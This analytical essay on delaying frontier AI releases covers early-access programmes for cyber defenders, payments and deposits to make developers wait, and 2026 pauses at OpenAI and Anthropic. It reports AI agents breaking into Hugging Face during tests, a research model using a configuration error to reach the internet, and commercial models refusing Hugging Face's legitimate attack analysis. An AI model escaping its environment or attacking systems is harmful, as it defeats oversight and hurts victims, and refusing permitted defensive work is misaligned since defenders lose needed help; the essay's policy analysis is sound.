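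The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers could therefore have a free substitute before a 24-week early-access window (about five and a half months) ended. They might still struggle to run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. Neither figure measures how long attackers actually take to gain these abilities.

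Restrictions can also hold back defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the records contained real attack code, so its staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face still recommended safeguards on hosted models, along with keeping a vetted model in reserve for such cases.

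*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares a defender-first window with permanent restriction and with immediate publication of the weights, with or without built-in safeguards. In the baseline, a window of 1.72 years followed by publication scores slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. In a search over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 44%, a window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 32% of combinations when the search covered wider ranges of assumptions, and in 8% when it covered narrower ones. Because the paper's inputs are assumptions, it can illustrate what the best policy depends on but can't settle which policy is best for a particular model.

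### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic ran the largest test of early access so far, giving Mythos Preview to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Participants would later pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release similarly capable models once it had better safeguards.

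In early June, Anthropic expanded its restricted cybersecurity programme from about 50 to about 200 organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Nine weeks after announcing the programme, it released Fable 5 to the public with blocks on cyber work and kept Mythos 5 for approved users. A manager at the company said the blocks were deliberately conservative and might also catch legitimate security work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). The US government suspended both models that month. Baran describes a phased return in which defenders in sectors such as energy and health care again came first, regaining Mythos 5 before Fable 5 came back.

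Since October, vetted users have fallen into three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and investigating attacks. Security teams, small firms, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
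- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Reviews can take weeks, and individuals can't apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small group that may test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government, and existing Glasswing members joined this tier automatically.

Most users must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic tested its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. For users without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded, and with Red Team Access, 34 did. The test doesn't show how well the tiers would stop somebody who disguises an attack or steals an approved user's account.

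OpenAI also restricts access to cyber abilities separately from the rest of the model. It was already vetting security researchers in June, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Other customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This should reduce what the public loses from delay, because people who want the model for writing or ordinary programming don't have to wait. However, it works only while users can't get around the blocks, and the government doubted this in Fable 5's case.

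### Many flaws found, few repaired

Early access has helped defenders find flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. By several counts, though, repairs overall have been much slower than discoveries.

| Count | Flaws | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, by Anthropic's own estimate | 530 | 75 |
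| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger in early September | 2,736 | 202 |
| Verified flaws from 33 partners (April to July) and Anthropic's own scans (April to October) | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 patches |

The September figures come from Garrity (2026), who works for the flaw-tracking company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The largest count comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The ledger and the partners' figures both suggest that about 7% of recorded flaws had a fix, although one patch can fix several flaws and some makers fix flaws without announcing it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity had counted 217 fixes by November 11.

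In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low numbers: most of the 90-day disclosure periods were still running, its count missed some repairs, and open-source maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By November, the first explanation no longer applied to flaws reported in spring. Overload is also a serious problem for the theory, because Landolt and colleagues consider at most three flaws at a time. They do find that testing and writing repairs matter most to defenders, which fits what happened.

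Nobody has shown how many attacks the head start prevented, because that would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model. In the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier doubts that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing them before users have installed fixes would put those users at risk. Both points can be right, but outsiders can't check the company's claims until the details are published.

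The value of a head start also depends on how many flaws remain. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, describes the optimistic case as a "huge but finite pool of flaws". If the pool is finite, each repair leaves attackers with less to find. But if new software adds flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, or each stronger model reveals flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need another head start with every release.

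### Who chooses the defenders, and who gains

Anthropic chose its first partners itself. It estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with them protects the most users per organisation, but it favours companies that are already large. Attackers may also move to targets without access, such as smaller banks and hospitals. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and lobbying takes up a larger share of a small hospital's budget than of a large bank's.

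Early access can also be worth money to those who get it. JPMorganChase could repair its software before rival banks had the same tool, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security to other companies. Nobody has measured how much business any partner gained. But a regulator that required early access for defenders would be giving them something valuable, so every company would have a reason to claim to be a defender.

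The developer can also gain from early access. Delay costs it less if it can charge selected customers during the window. Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview was about three times the $8 and $40 per million tokens it charges for the newer model described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though part of that difference may reflect higher running costs. In August the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product it sells to businesses, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". These benefits help explain why a developer might offer a window when no law requires it.

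A developer may keep a model restricted for too long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that restricted access protects a developer's revenue, usage data and control over customers, whether or not it makes anybody safer. A developer can also release a model too early if publishing the weights would undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. The developer's own preference is therefore a poor guide to how long early access should last.

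Glasswing had no fixed deadline like the one in Arora, Telang and Xu's analysis. A deadline would push partners to finish their repairs sooner, but it could come before the repairs were done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests tying the window to results instead, such as tested patches and the number of open-source programs covered. That only works if an outsider checks the results, since the developer may profit from a longer window and the partners from keeping their advantage. Anthropic said in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing, but in October it was still vetting applicants itself, with the US government involved only for the highest tier.

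## Paying developers to wait

A developer that can charge selected customers for early access recovers some of the cost of a delay. A funder could cover that cost for other developers in several ways.

| Way of paying | What earns the payment | What the funder has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per week | Keeping a finished model off the market | That the developer would otherwise have released it |
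| Payment for testing | Running agreed tests | The test records and the bills |
| Prize | Reaching a stated result, such as withstanding attacks by outside testers | The result |
| Promise to buy | Selling a model that meets a stated standard | That the model meets the standard |
| Restored market time | Completing a long test | How long the test took |

### An offer for each week of delay

Suppose that holding back a finished model for a week is worth 60 to other people, after subtracting what they lose by not having it. The developer's cost of delay is either 20 or 100, and the funder doesn't know which. If the funder offers 60 for the week, the developer waits if its cost is 20 and releases if its cost is 100. Both choices are best for society, because waiting would bring a net gain of 40 in the first case and a net loss of 40 in the second.

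A charge of 60 for releasing early would lead to the same choices as the payment. But a developer that waits because of the charge loses 20, while one that accepts the payment is 40 better off than if it had released.

The funder gains nothing from this offer, since it pays 60 for a week that is worth 60. An offer of 21 would leave it 39 ahead, but only if the lower cost is 20. If that cost were 25, the developer would refuse the 21, and society would lose a net gain of 35.

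If the developer's cost of waiting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an offer of 30 would be best for the funder's own budget. The funder would gain 9 on average, but only 30% of developers would accept. An offer of 60 would persuade 60% of them and raise society's average gain from 13.5 to 18.

A government also has to raise the money through taxes, which discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the public an extra 30 cents, the best offer in this example falls from 60 to 37.5. Some worthwhile delays then don't happen, because paying for them would mean paying every other developer more too.

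The offer should also fall as further delay becomes less useful. If paid a constant 60 a week, a developer whose cost of waiting is 20 a week would never release. If the second week of delay is worth 35 and the third 15, the funder should offer those amounts, and the developer will release after two weeks.

### Paying for delays that would have happened anyway

Suppose the funder makes its offer of 60 to ten developers. Four would lose 20 by waiting, three would lose 100, and three were going to wait anyway because their own tests had found faults. Seven developers accept, so the funder pays 420 for four extra weeks of delay, which are worth 240.

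Society still gains 160 if the payments only transfer money. If raising the money costs an extra 30%, the gain shrinks to 34. That remaining gain would disappear if five developers, instead of three, would have waited anyway.

A developer can also claim that its model is finished when it isn't. If the model needs six more weeks of work, the developer could collect 360 for doing what it would have done without the offer. The funder could have outside testers compare the model as it was when the payments began with the version that is eventually released. But a large improvement wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because the payments are meant to give it time to improve the model. Signed customer contracts and computing power set aside for the launch would be better evidence that the model was ready.

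Payments can also make developers less careful during training. A developer that made its model safe before finishing it would not be paid to wait, and in the example it would give up a surplus of 40. Paying more to delay more dangerous models makes this problem worse. The funder could reduce it by also rewarding developers whose models are safe when training ends, though that would cost more.

### Why both rivals have to wait

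The payment needed to cover the cost of delay depends on what rivals do. The table shows what a developer with one equally advanced rival might earn.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 80 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 130 | 100 |

If both wait, each earns only 20 less than if both release. But a developer that waits while its rival releases loses 100. The funder would have to pay at least 100 to persuade one developer to wait alone, and the rival's earnings would rise from 100 to 130. The public would get little for the money, because anyone who wanted to misuse the delayed model could use the rival's instead.

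The funder could instead offer each developer 60 on condition that both wait. Each then earns 140 if both wait, so neither gains by releasing alone, which earns 130. However, a developer that expects the other to release will still release too. The funder can prevent this by promising 110 to a developer that waits while its rival releases. Each developer is then better off waiting whatever the other does, so the funder never has to pay the 110.

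Another way to keep both developers waiting is to require a deposit that a developer forfeits if it releases early. If the deposit were above 50, the payment would have to cover only the 20 that each loses when both wait.

Paying developers to wait becomes harder as their number grows. If the payment depends on everyone waiting, each developer can threaten to spoil the deal unless it gets more. A developer that publishes its weights or works in a hostile country may refuse any offer. Developers may also fail to hold back without a funder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that risk a disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety. The disaster would end both firms' profits, yet without government intervention, the only equilibrium under some conditions is for both to keep racing.

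A funder might also offer something other than money. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, proposes a voluntary intermediary that would help AI companies share computing power, data and research. The intermediary would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

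Suppose cooperation would add 20 to the total value of two companies' projects. Finding a suitable exchange, writing the contract and checking that both sides keep to it would cost them 25, so they don't cooperate. If the intermediary can do all this for a fee of 8, each company gains 6. They might make the next deal directly to save the fee, but the intermediary could then exclude them from future deals.

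However, cooperation also speeds up the race. If a project's value grows by 10% a year, cooperation that adds 10% to it brings deployment about a year closer. The fee should therefore equal the extra harm expected from earlier deployment, and Kapelko warns that a lower fee would subsidise the race. If the right fee were above 20, the companies would refuse the deal and there would be no money for research. Kapelko assumes that, for big companies, the gains from cooperation will be far larger than the fee, but nobody has measured either. The scheme could also backfire if the research it pays for makes AI systems more capable.

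### Paying for tests and results

Paying for tests is easier to verify than paying for delay. In the earlier example of a developer that had to pay 0.4 for tests, testing first was better for society, but the developer expected 0.25 from immediate release and only 0.1 from testing. A contribution of slightly more than 0.15 would lead it to test first. Society would gain 0.1, more than enough to cover the extra cost of raising the money.

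A prize pays a developer only if it succeeds. Suppose a developer loses 20 for each week of delay and has a 50% chance of making its model withstand outside attacks after two more weeks of work. The delay costs 40, so the prize would have to be above 80 to make waiting worthwhile. The developer bears the risk of failure, and a small company may not be able to afford the loss. A developer whose model already meets the standard collects the prize without doing any more work.

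A funder that promises to buy a product gets something useful for its money. A health service could commit to spending a fixed sum on models that pass a demanding test, and extend the contract by a week for each week the test took. This would make up for some of the sales the developer lost during testing. But if a company expects to earn billions from other customers, the contract would have to be very large to affect its release date.

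### An auction that rewards safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest in which the reward depends on how a model compares with others. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, such as a score on safety tests, along with a submission deadline and a release date for all models that pass. It pairs the passing models at random and gives the more compliant model in each pair a premium, which could be a tax credit or permission to release sooner. The regulator must be able to bar models that fail, so a funder couldn't run this contest on its own.

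This is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Here the bid is what a developer spends on compliance, which it can't recover if it loses. With only a minimum standard, each developer would spend p, the cost of just meeting the minimum. With the premium, a developer that values it at v spends

p + ∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz

where f describes how the value of the premium varies among developers. The second term equals the developer's chance of winning times the average value that the developers it beats place on the premium. Bornstein and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium.

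Suppose meeting the minimum costs 0.5 and developers value the premium at anything from 0 to 0.5, spread evenly. A developer that values it at 0.4 will beat 80% of the others, and those it beats value the premium at 0.2 on average, so it spends an extra 0.16. The premium also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. Without it, a developer that would earn only 0.45 from release wouldn't spend 0.5 to meet the minimum. If that developer values the premium at 0.3, the contest is worth another 0.09 to it on average, so it enters.

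Bornstein and colleagues then assume two distributions for these values, one even and one bell-shaped, and calculate that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. The results depend on the cost of the minimum. With evenly spread values, their formula gives a rise in spending of about 19% if the minimum costs a quarter of the largest possible value of taking part, and about 12% if it costs half.

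These figures compare a rule with a premium to one without, so they show that extra money attracts developers and makes them spend more, but not that an auction is the best way to use the money. Splitting the same total among all developers that met the minimum would also increase participation, though it wouldn't encourage anyone to exceed the minimum.

The paper also miscalculates who takes part. It counts every developer whose total value is above the cost of the minimum, but if the minimum costs 0.5, a developer that values release and the premium at 0.275 each would lose about 0.12 by entering. The developers that do take part would therefore value the premium differently from what the formula assumes, and the percentages would change.

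Bornstein and colleagues also simulated 100,000 pairs of bidders and found that a developer earns less if it departs from the calculated bid. The simulation is a useful check on the algebra, but it can't show how real companies would respond because its developers follow the theory by design. Spending 20% more also doesn't mean that models are 20% safer. To support the assumption that more spending buys more compliance, the researchers trained small image classifiers to recognise gender. As the share of images from the minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. We can learn little from this about how much it costs to stop a language model from helping with cyberattacks.

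The common release date could reduce racing, because no developer gains by finishing before the deadline. But a developer that misses the deadline has to wait for the next round, so it may rush to meet it. Bornstein and colleagues find that if the auction is repeated, a developer still improving its model has an incentive to submit it early for a chance at an extra premium. The regulator could limit the number of submissions to reduce this incentive.

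A later paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), considers who else would pay for safety. In its analysis, businesses that build on a model pay more for a safer one because they bear some of the cost when it fails. Competition among them generally leads to more spending on safety. Subsidies increase both this spending and profits, but cost the regulator money. Audits with fines cost the regulator nothing extra, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and doesn't include a release date.

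### Giving drug companies back lost time

Drug companies also lose sales while they test. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of trials uses up a year of protection. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives qualifying companies back half a year for each year of trials. It adds at most five years and can't extend protection beyond 14 years after approval. The table applies these rules to a patent filed just as trials begin, ignoring the time regulators take to review the results.

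| Years in trials | Protection left at approval | Extension | Total after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 years | None | 16 years |
| 8 | 12 years | 2 years | 14 years |
| 12 | 8 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| 18 | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The extension replaces only part of the loss, so a drug that needs long trials still earns its maker less than one that needs short trials. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), a refereed study of cancer research, finds that this affects which drugs companies test. Trials take longer when patients survive longer, because researchers usually have to show that a drug extends life. For example, one prostate cancer trial took 3 years in patients whose cancer had spread, and another took 18 years in patients whose cancer had not. A private company paid for the short trial, and the government's National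 Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

Between 1973 and 2011, there were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body, just over 6,000 for cancers that hadn't, and fewer than 500 for preventing cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher is associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

Evidence from blood cancers suggests that delay itself discourages trials, rather than early cancers simply being harder to study. For blood cancers, regulators accept changes in blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. Budish and colleagues find no shortage of trials for the blood cancers with better survival. From this comparison, they estimate that shortening the wait by a year would raise research investment by 7% to 23%. The number of privately funded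 trials also falls more steeply as survival improves than the number of publicly funded trials does, which suggests that delay discourages companies more than is best for society.

Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer waits, a loss worth roughly $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. They identify two possible causes, impatient companies and patents that run during trials, but can't tell how much each contributes. Restoring patent time addresses only the second cause.

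They consider the Hatch-Waxman extension a step in the right direction. In their analysis, drugs with longer trials should get more protection after approval than drugs with shorter trials, not just some of the lost time back. They also show that a government with a fixed subsidy budget should pay more for projects that take longer, because fewer of those would go ahead without help and so less of the money is wasted. By the same logic, a funder of AI testing could pay mainly for long tests that developers rarely run unpaid.

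But a patent is valuable because it keeps rivals out, and AI developers have no similar protection for a model's place in the market. A government could restore the weeks a developer loses by waiting only if it held back competing models, which requires a power over release that a funder doesn't have. AI models also lose their lead much faster than drugs lose their patents. For a drug with 12 years of protection left, a year is a twelfth of the protected time. The median model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index stays there for seven weeks, and a twelfth of that is about four days. This comparison is crude, because models keep selling after they lose first place.

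The blood cancer results suggest that a funder could also pay to develop a quick test that reliably predicts later harm. Such a test would cut the cost of delay for every developer, and the funder wouldn't need to know any developer's private costs. However, training a model to pass a safety test may not make it safer, just as lowering levels of PSA, a protein that rises with prostate cancer, may not help patients live longer.

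### Vouchers for a faster review

The United States also rewards drug companies by speeding up its review of a different product. A company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease can receive a priority review voucher. According to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, the voucher cuts the Food and Drug Administration's review of a later drug from 10 months to about six. The company can use the voucher or sell it, and vouchers sell for more than $100 million. FDA Law Blog's *Enough Will They-Won’t They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs* (2026) reports that Cyprium Therapeutics recently sold one for $205 million.

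That price works out at about $51 million for each month saved. The sale therefore shows how much a company would pay to avoid delay, which AI regulators can't observe. The average company in the industry would probably pay less, because the companies that buy vouchers have the most to gain from speed.

The agency has awarded 63 of these vouchers for 47 rare diseases since 2012, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of the drugs companies would have developed anyway. The programme lapsed in December 2024, and Congress renewed it in February 2026 until September 2029. When it did so, it told the Government Accountability Office to re-evaluate the programme's effectiveness and report what the vouchers sold for, according to McGuireWoods (2026). A company that starts a long project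 can't be sure the reward will still exist when it finishes, and AI developers would face the same uncertainty with a fund that needed regular renewal.

A similar voucher for AI could speed up the review of a developer's next model as a reward for testing the current one thoroughly. But the next model is likely to be more capable, so it may need a longer review. Faster reviews also put pressure on regulators, and evidence on drug-review deadlines gives some reason to worry about rushed decisions. In the United States the voucher would currently be worth nothing, because no agency has to review an AI model before its release.

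## Promises to wait and agreements between developers

Developers can promise to delay release at no cost to the public, whereas paying them to wait requires a funder. In a race, each developer could gain from a promise that also binds its rivals. But a promise changes a developer's behaviour only if others can see a breach and the developer would lose more from a breach than it would gain. Qi finds that rivals who promise to delay release but face no penalty for breaking their word race exactly as they would have without the promise. Qi then treats a credible promise as one that a developer can't break at all, so the paper doesn't establish how large the penalty has to be.

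### How large a deposit has to be

In the two-developer race in Qi's draft, each developer earns 0.358 if both wait until 2.40. But if one releases a moment earlier, it earns 0.501 and the other earns 0.215.

Suppose each developer gives a deposit to a trustee, who returns it with interest at date 2.40 unless the developer has released before then. A developer that expects its rival to wait would gain 0.501 − 0.358 = 0.143 by breaking the agreement. A deposit of 0.143 cancels that gain, so neither developer does better by releasing early if the other waits.

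That deposit is too small to deter a developer that fears its rival will break the agreement first. If the developer keeps its word and the rival doesn't, it earns 0.215. By releasing first, it could earn up to 0.501, minus the deposit. The deposit must therefore be at least 0.501 − 0.215 = 0.286 to remove the incentive to release first.

| Deposit | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | One developer releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40 |
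| 0.10 | One releases at 0.65 and the other at 2.40 |
| 0.143 | Both wait until 2.40, or fear leads one to release at 0.81 |
| 0.20 | Both wait until 2.40, or fear leads one to release at 1.08 |
| 0.286 or more | Both wait until 2.40 |

Even a deposit that is too small delays the first release somewhat. If V is the value of the whole market at 2.40 (0.715 here) and s is the leader's share, the smaller deposit is (s − 1/2)V and the larger one is (2s − 1)V. The two deposits are 40% and 80% of what each developer earns when both wait, or $4 billion and $8 billion for a model that would earn its developer $10 billion.

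The trustee can halve the larger deposit by giving forfeited money to the developer whose rival broke the agreement. With a deposit of 0.143, that developer would receive 0.215 + 0.143 = 0.358, the same as if both had waited, so it would lose nothing from the breach. A deposit above 0.143 would leave it better off after a breach, which would give it a reason to accuse its rival falsely.

Deposits get harder to raise as the number of developers grows. If three developers waited, each would earn a third of V, or 0.238, but a developer that released first would still earn 0.501. The smaller deposit would therefore have to be 0.262, more than a developer earns by waiting. The trustee would also need a precise definition of release, since a developer might call its new model a preview for selected customers or an update to the old one.

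### A promise by one developer

A developer could also promise to wait regardless of what its rivals do. In the two-developer example, suppose one developer makes a binding promise not to release before 2.40. The other no longer has to hurry, so it releases just before 2.40, when its model is worth most, and earns 0.501. The developer that made the promise earns 0.215, the same as it would have in the race, and the first release is delayed from 0.38 to almost 2.40.

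With three developers, the same promise achieves nothing, because the other two still race each other and one of them releases at 0.17 anyway. Qi's example therefore supports Jared Kaplan's remark that holding back alone wouldn't help anyone, but only when at least two rivals can still race. The developer loses nothing by promising to wait only because Qi fixes the market shares in advance. In reality, a developer that waits may lose users whose feedback would have improved its next model.

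A developer that promises to wait is better protected if its promise takes effect only once its rival has made the same one. For example, a trustee can collect a deposit from each developer and return the first if the second never arrives. A promise to wait "unless the rival releases first" gives less protection, because the developer has already lost most of the market by the time it is free to release.

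### Cooperation without a penalty

Developers that compete over many models could enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose two developers agree to wait with every model, and if either rushes once, they race over every later model. Each earns 0.358 per model when both wait and 0.215 in a race. A developer that rushes gains 0.143 on the current model but loses 0.143 on each later one, so it keeps its word if the next model counts at least half as much to it as this one. Qi claims that such cooperation is easier when the first mover's advantage is small, but in this example the size of the advantage makes no difference, because a larger advantage raises the gain from rushing and the loss from later races equally.

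Cooperation among three developers requires the next model to count at least two-thirds as much as this one, and among n developers at least (n − 1)/n as much. At Qi's discount rate, income from a model that begins 2.40 later counts about 79% as much, so cooperation could survive with four developers but not with five. Cooperation among the 12 developers of very large models that Epoch AI counted in 2025 would require 92%.

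Developers also have to expect enough from future rounds to keep cooperating. Two developers at Qi's discount rate would no longer cooperate if there were a 40% chance that the current model would permanently decide the race. Tan analyses an extreme case in which the first to deploy AGI wins a permanent advantage and there is no next round in which to punish a breach.

For that case Tan proposes that the winner share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profit. In the earlier example, the two sides would race at an expected loss when the prize is between 12.5 and 37.5. If the loser received 40% of the prize, they would never race at an expected loss. But Tan also assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and it is unclear who could then force the winner to share.

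In Tan's analysis, when rivals check each other's work, the race slows during development but the final stage becomes less stable, presumably because a side that sees its rival close to success has a reason to deploy at once. Tan suggests combining verification with prize-sharing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise by an AI developer was a unilateral one, which Anthropic made in September 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels tied to its models' capabilities. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

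Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, explains why the company gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, so it gave up the promise before competition had made it hard to keep.

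Qi calls Anthropic's revision "a direct empirical confirmation" that voluntary commitments unravel under competition. One case can't confirm that, and Anthropic also gives a reason other than competition for the change. It found fixed lists of required safeguards too rigid for models that don't exist yet, and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. A developer can't keep a promise well if nobody knows in advance what it will require.

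The old pledge also failed both tests of a binding promise, because outsiders couldn't easily judge whether Anthropic's capabilities had outrun its safeguards, and the company could rewrite the policy with little penalty. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider notes that the policy had always allowed changes and had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had committed itself irrevocably.

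The change did hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes outsiders who regard it as a broken commitment, and some who no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. Customers seem to have minded less, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August, though nobody knows what it would have been if the pledge had stayed.

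A notice period would make such a pledge harder to abandon. Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. If changes took effect only after six months, the company would have to decide to abandon its pledge before it knew which rival it would be racing.

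### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
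| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Under the first promise, a developer waits when it has a secure lead. It gives up little, because it can use some of the lead for testing and still release first. But leads at the top of Epoch AI's index have typically lasted about seven weeks, and clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models is hard to get. The second promise lapses if a single competitor, in any country, fails to show that its models are safe.

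Both also apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the policy, a model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases, but Anthropic does not promise to.

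The safeguards in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply by default, whereas Anthropic's main promises bind only after it has evidence about its competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

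OpenAI's version is harder to escape unnoticed, because a release is public and the company has to announce its response. But if several developers had the same clause, a single careless rival could lower the standard for all of them, since each could cite the others' adjustments as a reason for its own. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would slow this decline. The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

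### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and all but one of these stops concerned training. The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Training or release |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Training |
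| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Training |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Training and internal use |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when OpenAI shelved it | Release |

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) both report. OpenAI still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The pause may have delayed that launch, but outsiders can't tell by how much. OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

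The second training pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and it repaired the flaws they found before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which is less than a quarter of the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index.

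A training pause and a release delay protect against different harms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in OpenAI's tests, so no promise about release dates would have stopped them. Pausing training or internal use reduces the danger from unreleased models, but the company still earns money from models already on sale, and those can still be misused. A company that delays only the release loses revenue from the new model but can go on training a stronger one in-house.

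In each case, OpenAI stopped because its systems had failed or its tests had found faults, not to keep a promise to a rival. This suggests that a visible accident can make a developer cautious even in a close race. The July attack was embarrassing and could be traced to one company. Harm that is spread over many victims, or that nobody can trace, would put much less pressure on a developer to stop.

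### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can see a release within minutes, but they can't see when a company trains a model. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and told the public on October 23. If it had promised its competitors a longer pause, they might not have learned for three weeks that it had broken the promise.

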